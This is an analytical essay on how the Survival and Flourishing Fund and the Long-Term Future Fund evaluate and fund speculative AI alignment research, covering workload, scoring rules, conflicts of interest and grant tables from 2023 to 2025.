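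He attributed this to having more money than good applicants. If any one recommender had controlled the whole budget, they would have returned a substantial part of it. A group mostly had to convince one recommender that funding it was better than not spending the money, and any enthusiasm the recommender had beyond that affected only the size of the grant.

The low bar helped unusual applicants, but the evaluators' checks hurt them. Applicants with no track record did badly when evaluators asked whether they knew the team, and legally or reputationally awkward projects made evaluators uncomfortable. Theorists whose agenda few specialists shared had trouble explaining their impact in familiar terms. Mowshowitz worried that people who try a few very ambitious projects and have nothing concrete to show soon look like failures. He also thought some six- and seven-figure grants were made after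 remarkably little investigation.

This is one recommender's account, and he disagreed with most of his colleagues about effective altruism, whose organisations got more than half of the money. But he stood by its general sections in July 2026. The supply of good applicants has grown since the account was written. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes an abundance of worthy causes in 2024 and even more good applications in 2025, many from organisations growing beyond what the recommenders could support. By 2026 Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more money than the round was going to have. An unusual group now competes with other good groups rather than with the option of saving the money.

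### Thirty hours and 200 applications

SFF tells recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. In 2026 they had about 200 applications to consider, up from about 120 in 2025, even after speculators had filtered them. A recommender who spent all 30 hours reading would have about nine minutes for each application. Twelve recommenders dividing $63.64 million would direct an average of about $5.3 million each, or roughly $177,000 per expected hour of work.

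In his July 2026 report, thezvi wrote that he had consistently spent more than 30 hours on SFF, sometimes several times more, and still felt badly short of time, even though he already knew many of the applicants. He found that nobody could keep that many applications in their head, even with extensive notes, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". Some of the required work seemed unproductive to him, especially going back through all the applications several times. He still viewed SFF positively overall and praised its better tools, including AI tools.

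*SFF is very suboptimal* is a harsher account by another recommender in the same round. Commenters call the author Zach, and he is almost certainly Zach Stein-Perlman, whose profile says that he researches philanthropic priorities and previously ran ailabwatch.org. If so, he has also been an SFF grantee, because SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch in 2025, including $170,000 already received as a Speculation Grant. He therefore had nothing obvious to gain from annoying the fund.

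He estimated that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money, but he objected to the waste in the process. One task gave recommenders an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. He thinks he read none of the applications in full because they were so long, and he says recommenders often worked from AI summaries. A recommender's budget is also indirectly tied to the time they put in, so anyone who wants influence has a reason to work far more than 30 hours.

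He also thought that many recommenders lacked grantmaking experience and that several were predictably bad choices. Even if the funder ignores them, he argued, their places could have gone to someone better. A colleague from the same round endorsed the whole post.

Ethan, who runs SFC, replied in the comments. His reply corrected several facts and left the main complaint about time mostly standing:

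- **Workload.** SFF asked recommenders to skim about 200 proposals but required opinions on only 50. It asked for 80 more skims than in 2025 and otherwise the same work. The critic had already mentioned the 50 evaluations, as an example of work that he would not have chosen to do in 30 hours.
- **Division of labour.** The critic wrote that every recommender evaluated every application that might interest them, with little to coordinate the work. Ethan answered that recommenders had divided up the proposals, using a tool in the app to mark their interest and claim applications for closer study. Both can be true, because a tool that lets people claim work does not make anyone responsible for what nobody claims.
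- **Software.** A bug that made it impossible to finish the skimming task affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day of the report. Staff, not an AI, had written the confusing short names for proposals. The edit log showed one of the critic's notes reverted and three cut short.
- **The application form.** The Speculation Grant request is part of the main form, and applicants may skip the question about why they need money quickly. Ethan argued that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention.
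- **Speed.** The critic counted five months from the deadline to the decisions, once a year. Ethan pointed to the Speculation Grants, of which speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May.

The reply is most convincing about speed. The $8 million is about an eighth of what the main round recommended, and much of it presumably reached groups months before September. An applicant without a Speculation Grant has to wait for the main round, and SFF warned that money from that round might arrive as late as the end of December, eight months after the deadline. If the 2027 round keeps the same calendar, a group that applied a day late, on April 23, 2026, will wait 17 months for a decision.

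Ethan's argument for the long form is less convincing. The form takes about as long to fill in for a small request as for a large one, so it is hardest on people who ask for little and have no staff to write applications. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which got $1,022,000 in 2025, can spare a person for a week more easily than AFFINE can. Applications also grew by two thirds in a year despite the form. One commenter who was used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health found SFF's form much easier, though full of near-duplicate questions, so the burden is probably modest by the standards of academic science.

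### Memory, steering and commissioned work

In a companion post, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, the same critic does not conclude whether an S-process or a foundation with permanent staff is better, and he blames most of SFF's problems on poor execution. But some of the advantages he credits to foundations are hard to reproduce with a panel that SFF assembles each year.

A foundation can make one person responsible for a grantee over many years, and that person learns whether the group delivers on its promises. Nobody at SFF has that job. The critic wrote that SFF has no institutional knowledge and that a new panel starts over every year.

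A reply in the comments called both claims overstatements. Besides the three to six recommenders who come back, SFF has paid staff at SFC who carry knowledge from year to year, and the 30 to 40 speculators also stay on. Habryka went further and claimed that an S-process could become much better at institutional knowledge than Coefficient Giving, but admitted that this is largely unproven. The returning recommenders mean that the panel isn't completely new. The complaint still partly stands, because a returning recommender may not have followed a particular group in the meantime, and SFF tells applicants that different people with different opinions will probably read their next application.

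A foundation can also steer its grantees by attaching conditions to a grant or promising support for next year if the work goes well. A recommender can only tell a group what he or she would like it to do. The group has little reason to listen, since it can't know whether that recommender will have any money to direct next time.

Commenters added that foundations can commission work by finding people to do a project they want and offering them money. SFF lets recommenders ask organisations to apply, and Shapira publicly urged his audience to apply. But a recommender who serves for a few months and then returns to another job can't promise applicants funding. One commenter who commissions projects in reproductive genetics said that each such grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months, and that this effort is easily wasted without a reasonably firm budget.

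Another commenter suggested that speculators could do part of this work, and somebody objected that they have too little money for projects that need hundreds of thousands of dollars. That objection is fair in biology, where laboratories are expensive, but a theorist mostly needs a salary, and the 2025 Speculation Grants to Wentworth and Payor were already around $200,000 each. Speculators are therefore better placed than anyone else at SFF to commission alignment theory.

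### Which complaints matter to a small theory group

The shortage of reading time probably does the most damage. A recommender can understand a proposal to test a new AI model for deceptive behaviour from a half-page summary. A proposal about how an idealised agent should reason about copies of itself will look like nonsense to most people after 20 seconds, and an AI summary may drop the one step that makes it interesting. The group behind such a proposal depends on a recommender who knew its work before the round began. The extra recommenders in the special tracks make that more likely. But as applications increase, recommenders are less likely to discover the group by reading.

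The next most serious problem for a theory group is the lack of a permanent contact. Theorists seldom have a decisive recent result to show, so the best evidence is often how their ideas have developed over five years, and a new reader doesn't have time to reconstruct that. The application form is a smaller burden for a group, though a lone researcher who must also find a fiscal sponsor will notice it.

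The long wait is much harder on a researcher with three months of savings than on one with a Speculation Grant for a year's salary. The speculators' decisions therefore matter a lot, but speculators may be anonymous and don't publish their reasons. A recommender can still whitelist a group that the speculators pass over, but must first notice it among the applications that SFF does not require anyone to evaluate.

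## Judgement by committee: how the Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided

At the LTFF, each application had one manager responsible for assessing it. A small theory group has no such guarantee at SFF, where recommenders choose which of 200 applications to study. But if other LTFF managers also scored the application, their scores were averaged with the first manager's, which limited the effect of that manager's enthusiasm.

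### From application to payment

In the LTFF's early years, the managers worked in rounds. In the April 2019 round, they combined independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). CEA then checked that it could make each payment and that each grant fitted CEA's charitable purposes. In 2020 there were three rounds, with about 50 applications in each. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with applications at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) calls this the biggest change she pushed for and guesses that it brought in good projects that other funders had no way to receive.

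Applying took little time. In a question thread that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held that December, one respondent first advised applicants with a well-developed project to spend 30 to 60 minutes on the application, then later raised this to between one and four hours. More polish would probably not improve the odds.

The chair assigned each application to a "principal investigator", the manager who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. If the average exceeded the funding threshold, the grant went to the host charity for legal and practical checks. Grantees later had to report how they spent the money. If a grant was awkward for the charity, or needed more context than a short public write-up could give, the managers sometimes passed it to a private donor, with the applicant's permission.

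### What a champion needed from the others

The threshold was 2.5 in December 2020. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, it had historically varied between 2.0 and 2.5 and had by then risen to 2.9.

If one manager gives a project +5 and two others give it 0, the average is 1.67, which is below every threshold the fund is known to have used. To pass at a threshold of 2.5, the project would need the other two scores to add up to more than 2.5, for example a 1 and a 2.

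In a comment under the 2023 post, one manager said that a zero was supposed to mean the grant did as much good as burning the money, and that negative scores meant harm. So a sceptic who moves from 0 to 1.5 concedes that the project would do some good, though not enough to deserve funding. The table shows the average score that the other voters must exceed when a champion gives +5.

| Threshold | One other voter | Two others | Four others |
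|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.85 | 2.38 |

At a threshold of 2.0, a project with one champion could pass even if two colleagues saw almost no value in it. At 2.9, those colleagues had to rate it nearly as highly as the weakest projects the fund had accepted a year earlier. The champion also loses influence as more people vote, and can't compensate with a higher score because the scale stops at 5. A manager who thinks a project is a hundred times better than a typical grant can score it no higher than one who thinks it is excellent.

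With averaging, a mildly positive score can also make a project fail. If a champion gives +5 and a colleague gives +1, the project averages 3 and passes the 2.5 threshold. If a third manager also gives +1, the average falls to 2.33 and the project fails.

Unlike the S-process, this rule lets managers distinguish projects they think are harmful from those they are indifferent to. A manager who expects a project to do harm can give it −5. With three voters that amounts to a veto, since the average would be only 1.67 even if the other two gave +5. The managers used negative scores cautiously. One said they gave a low positive score to grants they only weakly suspected of harm, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave negative scores but offered to change or delete them if others felt strongly. The fund briefly tried weighting votes but dropped the idea, though the manager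 who mentioned this had forgotten why.

On paper, a grant's strong advocate needed at least mild support from the other managers. Someone replying in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 thread described the rule in much the same way, saying that an "excited minority" could pass a grant the majority would not have approved, as long as the others weren't strongly against it. The writer thought this was close to the best possible rule and wondered about lowering the threshold further.

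In practice the number of voters mattered more than the formula. When the managers answered questions again in September 2023, they said that about two or three people rated each application, with more for large or borderline grants (Zhang 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*). A manager wrote in the same thread that for the vast majority of grants, one person did the evaluation and the chair then did a sanity check. If the chair's check counted as the second vote, a grant the investigator rated +5 would pass the 2.9 threshold as long as the chair gave it at least a 1.

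A manager who both investigated a grant and advocated for it could therefore get it approved nearly alone. A manager who would have supported an application might never look at it if the chair had not assigned it to them. Each manager often received similar applications, so proposals in alignment theory probably tended to go to the same person, whose opinion of the field could decide most of them.

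Someone replying in the 2020 thread suggested that the managers look back at grants on which their scores had differed widely and see how those had turned out. This would help show whether champions were usually right, and so whether the fund should seek consensus or support anything that excited at least one manager. The managers had the scores to do this, but they don't seem to have published such a comparison.

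### Practitioners with a few hours a week

The fund relied on part-time managers by design. In the August 2026 closing announcement, the outgoing lead explained that the fund had largely depended on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do, such as research, policy or running organisations, and a minority of it making grants. Someone who works on alignment every day doesn't have to learn from an application which problems are open and who does careful work.

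Zhang made a related argument when he described the ideal chair. As he understood the history of funding for new scientific fields, the funder should be good at the science, but not necessarily among the best, so that mediocre scientists or non-technical people don't end up setting the research agenda. He ruled himself out mainly because he doubted he could be reliable enough, and added that his technical understanding wasn't deep enough to make him more than an acceptable fit.

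The managers in December 2020 were volunteers, with Matt Wage as chair. Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Adam Gleave was an AI researcher who later co-founded FAR AI. Habryka ran LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears. Bergal had been a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, and a trader at a cryptocurrency hedge fund. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had joined by late 2021 and later left. In 2023 the managers included Zhang, whose background was in forecasting and general research, and Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds.

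The managers' preferences differed in ways that mattered to unusual applicants. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Habryka thought research on the long-term future suited independent researchers well, and some managers distrusted the incentives in universities. Bergal liked paying talented people to find out whether they were suited to AI safety. She reasoned that if one of them turned out to be good, a small grant had in a sense bought a lifetime of research. Her view favours applicants without a track record more than heterodox ideas.

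The managers' expertise did not guarantee that they would support an agenda few specialists share. One manager in the 2020 thread was willing to fund any AI safety work that a sufficiently large subset of smart researchers would find promising. This standard allows the manager to fund research they personally doubt, but it may exclude a theorist whose work only three or four people admire. Zhang reported in 2023 that one manager sometimes believed a project could save the world while others thought it was useless.

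The managers' backgrounds also shaped the fund's priorities. A commenter in 2020 pointed out that almost all of them came from AI and calculated that AI projects had received about 19 times as much money as work on pandemics. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, replied that the fund received few applications about pandemics. Both explanations may be right, since people in biosecurity had less reason to apply to a committee of AI specialists. When money ran short in 2023, the managers reserved almost all of it for alignment, and one of them said nobody objected.

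Donors also influenced the managers' willingness to take risks. The April 2019 grants drew heavy criticism on the EA Forum. A commenter noticed that none of the grants in the 2020 reports looked obviously dumb, and suspected that the managers were now choosing projects that informed donors could approve of at first glance. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards safer grants, and thought this pressure had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. For this reason, he regretted the departure of Alex Zhu, an earlier manager. Gleave answered that grants that donors can understand make the fund more accountable and bring in more money. He also said that he voted on the fund's grants much as he would give his own money, though he was more careful about conflicts of interest.

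A more basic problem with the theory was that the people it favoured as managers had better uses for their time. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and Bergal wrote that those who left generally wanted to concentrate on their other work. She found it hard to recruit new ones, especially in technical alignment, partly because she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take the job. A former manager drew the opposite conclusion to the fund's and proposed hiring people with more time and less expertise. In their experience, managers had little time, training or support but a fair amount of power.

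The former manager is probably right about ordinary applications, such as a graduate's request for a few months of study. These need someone who checks references and answers emails promptly. But to judge unusual theory, a full-time generalist would have to ask an expert anyway, and the choice of expert would largely determine the answer.

### The funding bar and the 2023 cash shortage

In 2020 the managers funded whatever exceeded their threshold, about $1.5 million a year, without explicitly considering how much money they had. In 2021 and 2022 they tried to match the threshold of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so that the main funders would apply roughly the same one. As of December 2020, they had accepted between 15% and 30% of the applications they did not immediately discard. Bergal and colleagues put the figure at 54% in the December 2021 payout report.

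In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had been major donors to similar projects, so the collapse reduced the money available and sent more applicants to the LTFF. The managers raised the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5, and then to 2.9 by August 2023. Bergal estimated that the first increase would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022.

The bar followed donations closely because the fund didn't save for bad years. It evened out its spending over months, but by default it sought more applications and lowered the bar when it received a windfall, and raised the bar when money was short. The managers argued that donors and larger foundations were better placed to invest money for later. The same project, scoring 2.3, would have been funded in October 2022 but rejected a few months later.

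The 2023 post on marginal grants showed donors what each level of funding would buy over six months. Parikh ranked the previous half-year's applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-ranked. He and Zhang picked some applications at random from each funding level, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples. The table gives two examples for each level.

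| Money raised over six months | Threshold | Examples of what the extra money would fund |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to study failures of AI models for a year; $4,000 for an expert to work with a biosecurity team for three weeks |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year's work on a new approach to interpretability; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
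| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series on AI into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to move into agent foundations; $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security; $2,000 to present an alignment paper that the managers thought unimportant |

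When the post appeared, the fund had reserves and firm promises of about $1 million and was asking for $5 million.

The hypothetical agent foundations grant is the closest to SFF's heterodox theory projects, and the fund would have made it only at its most generous past threshold. But the applicant had already received money to learn machine learning safety and had achieved little, so readers can't tell the managers' opinion of the subject from their opinion of the person. The fund's donors could have learned more from an example with a strong theorist.

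A second list, published in November 2023, gives a somewhat clearer case. Its examples were the most promising applications that the managers had recently refused for lack of money. One was for $130,000 to fund a year of independent alignment research on topics including collective identity and reflective stability, roughly whether an agent would keep its goals when it thought about changing them. The applicant had written several well-received posts. The amount requested probably counted against the project as much as the topic did, since the average grant in the preceding year had been about $35,000.

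The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, from November 2024, describes nine fictionalised projects at or just below the funding bar, costing between $6,000 and $175,000. None is in agent foundations. The AI researchers on the list mostly have publications at major conferences or contributions to public benchmarks. In August 2023, by contrast, Zhang described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate with some signs of ability and an unconvincing proposal. Such applicants had been just above the bar before November 2022. If the examples are representative, a newcomer without a track record had a much harder time getting funded in 2024 than in early 2022.

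Managers' scores were less precise than their decimal places suggest. Managers scored carefully only near the funding threshold, and they mostly estimated how likely an application was to reach it, not its value per dollar. In 2023, one manager guessed that they made an explicit calculation for 5% to 20% of grants.

The rest depended on comparison and experience. One manager had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as grants to independent researchers, and then applied rules of thumb to each application. Another compared each project with an imagined break-even grant, one just good enough to make. If a theorist asked for $100,000 and the break-even grant cost $25,000, the question was whether funding the theorist was worth more than four break-even grants. This seems a sensible method for speculative research, because a calculation would mostly multiply guesses. But managers who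 imagine different break-even grants can give different scores even if they agree about the theorist.

### Slow answers and little feedback

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. In the September 2023 thread, a manager estimated that the fund made its roughly 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time people. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is an average of about 3.4 hours per application, including weak ones. SFF's twelve recommenders together have about 1.8 hours per application if they work only the expected hours, and SFF's grants are far larger. The LTFF's difficulty was getting busy people to put in those hours at the right time.

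Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean was 54 days over the fund's whole history, because a few applicants waited a very long time. The website had promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. In the summer of 2023 the managers put roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that had passed the bar on hold until they knew how much money they would have. Some applicants apparently didn't know about this. One who had applied in late April wrote twice over four months and received no reply, and a manager apologised.

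A commenter in the September thread said that the fund couldn't get the basics right and that donors might look for another alternative to Open Philanthropy. The managers disagreed about whether this was fair. Zhang called the criticism very fair and said that as a manager he had often felt that he didn't have things under control. Parikh thought it unfair, because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview, another grantmaker. An experienced charity fundraiser guessed that 80% of foundations took longer than two months.

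Even the LTFF's slow average compares well with the five months that SFF's main round took in 2026. But applicants can plan around SFF's published calendar, whereas the LTFF's stated deadlines gave false confidence to people deciding whether to leave a job.

Bergal traced the delays to the structure of the fund. Its part-time managers had no formal boss, and once applications arrived continuously they could no longer set aside a few busy weeks for each round. She had become a bottleneck, since she assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and checked the decisions. Managers now rarely discussed grants, and she wrote that a "lively epistemic forum" had turned into a "solitary grantmaking machine". That change affected the quality of decisions as well as their speed, because a champion can persuade a sceptic to move from 0 to 1.5 in a conversation but has little chance to do so when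 each manager works through a separate queue.

The managers also rarely gave reasons to people they rejected and gave limited feedback to those they funded, Zhang admitted. This is a serious loss for an unorthodox theorist, because a refusal might mean that the investigator thought the agenda confused, doubted the applicant's ability or found the salary too high, or that the fund had run out of money, and each of these calls for a different response. Zhang advised rejected applicants not to trust his judgement too much and to continue if they still believed in the project.

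To relieve the shortage of time, Zhang moved to nearly full-time work for EA Funds, at least temporarily, and the fund brought in guest managers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) also advertised for a full-time chair to lead strategy, fundraising, management and grant evaluation. This was a partial move away from the idea that practitioners should run the fund in their spare time. Bergal thought that if nobody filled such a role, it might be worth considering a return to rounds or a set of independent grantmakers.

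### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The managers could judge unproven people quickly because they knew so many of them, or knew someone who did. Habryka gave this as a reason the fund was well suited to making grants to individuals. These connections also meant managers regularly assessed friends, colleagues and collaborators.

Vollmer acknowledged in 2020 that the fund had communicated badly about conflicts of interest. He said some donors had seen conflicts in the 2019 grants where there were none or where the managers had handled them properly, but he remembered one case that they may not have handled well. The fund's policy was to allow grants despite possible conflicts, with safeguards to keep them from affecting decisions. He wrote that he would like to publish an updated policy once he got to it, but if it ever appeared, it is hard to find. The usual safeguard seems to have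 been recusal. Zhang said in 2023 that he had a small conflict with one research group and would probably recuse himself if the group applied for funding.

Recusal can greatly reduce a project's chances under an averaging rule. If the manager who gives +5 withdraws and the other two score the project 0, it has no chance. Even if a sceptic agrees to give 1.5, the average is too low without the +5. SFF's conflict rule could keep a heterodox group's best-informed allies from directing money to it, and the LTFF's rule had the same effect, with fewer people left to replace them.

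Recusal also doesn't address the broader problem that the former manager raised. They had left because they lacked time while serving on the board of Effective Ventures, the fund's legal host, after the FTX collapse. They did not return because they had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. In a rough count of how about 200 applicants had heard of the fund, 50% to 60% named the effective altruism community, which supports part of that description. The former manager thought the fund had recruited its managers from too narrow a pool and that many more people could do the job well with enough time and support.

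## One strong supporter against broad agreement: SFF's record with speculative alignment groups

The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, so a project usually needed some support beyond its strongest advocate. SFF says its method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund. SFF doesn't publish reasons for individual grants, but since 2024 its tables have split each recommendation by source: the main, freedom and fairness tracks, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves average everyone else's. These amounts give some idea of whether speculative groups depend on one strong supporter.

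### Thirteen grants from 2025

The table below shows thirteen grants for conceptual or interdisciplinary alignment work from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. SFF doesn't label grants this way, so the selection is a judgement. The first seven are for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal agent would believe, want and do. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Grant | Subject | Main | Freedom | Synthetic Mean | Total |
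|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, technical research | What an agent is, in mathematical terms | 43 | 97 | 25 | 165 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | Algorithms that reason in ways people can understand | 0 | 64 | 15 | 79 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | A theory of how agents learn and choose | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | The mathematics of how a reasoner forms concepts | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 |
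| John Wentworth | Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 |
| David Lorell | The same question, in collaboration with Wentworth | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | Foundations of formal verification | 105 | 34 | 63 | 202 |
| PIBBSS | Bringing researchers from the natural and social sciences into alignment | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 1,014 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems (ACS) | How many AI systems and people behave together | 17 | 689 | 0 | 706 |
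| Timaeus | How structure forms inside neural networks during training | 80 | 195 | 1 | 276 |
| Topos Institute | Applications of category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics | 7 | 211 | 2 | 220 |
| Live Theory | Theories that AI could help adapt to each situation | 69 | 59 | 0 | 128 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Metaphysical questions in mathematical form | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

The thirteen grants total $4.10 million, or 12% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. Of this money, 70% came through the three freedom recommenders, 22% through the six main track recommenders and 8% through the Synthetic Mean Recommender. In the whole round, these shares were 41%, 44% and 10%. The fairness recommenders directed nothing to the thirteen.

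The result doesn't depend much on borderline choices. A reader might leave out Timaeus because it runs many experiments, but the freedom track's share would still be 69%. Adding MIRI would raise the share to 77%.

Speculative work therefore appears to have relied heavily on three people, though PIBBSS and ACS account for 42% of the money, and the freedom recommenders supplied 98% of what they got. Without those two groups, the freedom track's share falls to 49%, the main track's rises to 37%, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender's rises to 15%, which is above its share of the whole round.

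Agent foundations looks very different from the other work on the list. The next table shows the share of its money that each source directed to the two sets of grants.

| Source | Seven agent foundations grants | Six other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Freedom track | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | 9.6% | 0.1% |

The main and freedom recommenders were about equally keen on agent foundations, but the average of all the curves favoured it twice as strongly as either track did. All seven projects received money through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, compared with fewer than a third of the other programmes in the round. One would expect this if several recommenders thought the work was good but each liked something else better, but not if a single enthusiast had backed these projects against a sceptical panel.

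The panel's make-up may explain some of this. Two of MIRI's leaders sat in the main track, and no other institute did more to establish agent foundations as a field, so this panel was more likely than most to understand Sam Eisenstat's work. The two may not have been able to fund it themselves, because MIRI is the receiving charity for half of the grant, which might count as a conflict of interest. SFF doesn't show which main track recommenders supplied the $251,000.

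Support for these groups was also less broad if the fairness recommenders' curves for them were at or near zero, because the other nine people would then account for all or nearly all of the average.

### What money from the average can and cannot show

FAR AI received $919,000, of which $676,000 came through the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, received $756,000, of which $431,000 came through the recommender. Both received more through the recommender than from any track. Only three other programmes did: the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

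FAR AI and GovAI seem easy for a panel to agree on, since both are established organisations whose work is easy to explain. Both also asked for most of their money as matching pledges at a rate of 0.25, which gives the largest boost to a group's evaluation. That boost could lift a group the panel found merely decent above one it admired. In return, GovAI had to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere to collect its full pledge of $696,000.

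None of the seven agent foundations grants included a matching pledge. Their money came from the average without any boost, so their support is more impressive per dollar than FAR AI's. Pledges made up two thirds of the money for the other six grants, and nearly all the pledged money was for PIBBSS, ACS and Timaeus. PIBBSS had chosen a matching rate of 1, so the boost may account for part of its million dollars. It also had to raise $994,000 from other donors by June 30, 2026 to collect the full amount, so even an enthusiastic supporter at SFF could guarantee it only $20,000.

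A zero in the Synthetic Mean column is weak evidence that most recommenders thought poorly of a group. The algorithm counts money from every source, so the Synthetic Mean Recommender may add nothing once one strong supporter has given a group $600,000, even if it would otherwise have given the first $50,000. ACS is probably an example. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $64,000 for it, with $52,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and $12,000 from the freedom track. In 2025 the freedom recommenders gave it $689,000 and the Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing, though the rest of the panel may have liked ACS just as much as before.

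Recommenders sometimes object to grants funded through the average. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $108,000 through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, although at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. The only other disendorsed grant that year was $30,000 to the company Zig Zag Technology. No recommender disendorsed any of the thirteen, so those who gave PIBBSS nothing may have thought it a poor use of money, but not bad enough to say so in public.

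A simulation by SFF offers another way to tell whether a group had one strong supporter or broad agreement. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists groups that would have gained at least $100,000, or at least 10% of what they had asked for, if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger.

With $15 million more in the round, Timaeus would have received a further $450,000 and Topos a further $260,000, more than doubling both grants. PIBBSS does not appear on the list. Its supporters had probably given about as much as they thought it could use, and nobody else wanted to add more. So it is hard to guess how much a group would gain from a bigger budget by looking at its original grant. Timaeus got about a quarter as much as PIBBSS in the actual round but had much more to gain from another donor.

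### Where speculators and recommenders disagreed

An unusual group can also find a strong supporter among the speculators, who approve quick grants before the main evaluation. Speculators gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000 in 2024 and $235,000 in 2025, while the recommenders' curves produced $53,000 and $85,000. An applicant keeps the larger amount, so the institute was due $495,000 over the two years, compared with $138,000 in recommendations.

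The institute's supporters among the recommenders also changed. Its whole recommendation came from the freedom track in 2024 and from the main track in 2025. The freedom recommenders had more than four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024 but gave the institute none of it.

The gap may exaggerate the disagreement. Once speculators have paid a group $235,000, any recommendation below that sum gives it no more money. A recommender who noticed this would do better to direct the money to a group that would receive it, however much they liked the institute. Still, the simulation suggests that the recommenders' interest was modest, since another $15 million would have raised the institute's recommendation by only $40,000, to $125,000.

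The largest disagreement of 2024 also involved conceptual work. Speculators gave $480,000 to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which applies moral and political philosophy to AI, while the recommenders' curves produced a recommendation of $32,000. That year Speculation Grants exceeded final recommendations by $0.85 million in total. The lab and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute accounted for about three quarters of the excess.

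Speculators have not always been more generous to theory groups. In 2025 they gave PIBBSS only $20,000 and ACS $30,000, which did little more than qualify the two groups for the round. But speculators can back a group before the recommenders favor it. In the second round of 2023, they gave the Topos Institute $70,000 when the recommenders would have given it $4,000. The recommenders then gave Topos $213,000 in 2024 and $220,000 in 2025. The speculators may have seen the merits of Topos a year early, or their $70,000 may have helped Topos do something that impressed the next panel. The philosophy lab, by contrast, is missing from the 2025 table.

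### The same groups from 2023 to 2026

The next table lists amounts for ten conceptual or heterodox recipients across three rounds, in thousands of dollars. The 2023 column combines amounts from SFF and Lightspeed Grants because SFF announced them together. Where a Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation, the table shows the recommendation.

| Recipient | Second round of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
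|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | 244 | 64 | 706 |
| PIBBSS | 186 | – | 1,014 |
| Topos Institute | 4 | 213 | 220 |
| Timaeus | 455 | 343 | 276 |
| Eisenstat | – | 103 | 593 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | – | 53 | 85 |
| James Payor | 266 | – | 202 |
| MIRI | – | 54 | 1,607 |
| AI Safety Camp | – | – | 200 |
| Orthogonal | 493 | – | – |

Few of these groups could have planned on the next year's money. ACS lost about three quarters of its support in 2024, then got eleven times its 2024 amount in 2025. MIRI's recommendation grew thirtyfold in one year. Topos's recommendation rose from $4,000 to $213,000 in 2024 and then barely changed, while Timaeus's fell in both later rounds.

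The freedom track probably explains most of the success in 2025. In 2024 its three recommenders directed about $1.1 million each, $3.29 million in total, while the six in the main track averaged almost $2 million. In 2025 the freedom recommenders averaged $4.7 million and the main track $2.5 million. At least two of the three freedom recommenders, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years, so the people who had liked Topos and MIRI in 2024 had about four times as much money to direct in 2025.

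SFF doesn't explain the increase. The most natural reading is that Tallinn trusted these recommenders more than before, but a track's total also depends on how far its members' curves extend.

The larger budget did not raise every group's funding equally. Topos got $213,000 from the freedom track in 2024 and $211,000 in 2025, while ACS went from $12,000 to $689,000 and MIRI from $54,000 to $1,561,000. Some of these changes must reflect new opinions, new plans or smaller savings, but the amounts alone don't show which of these mattered.

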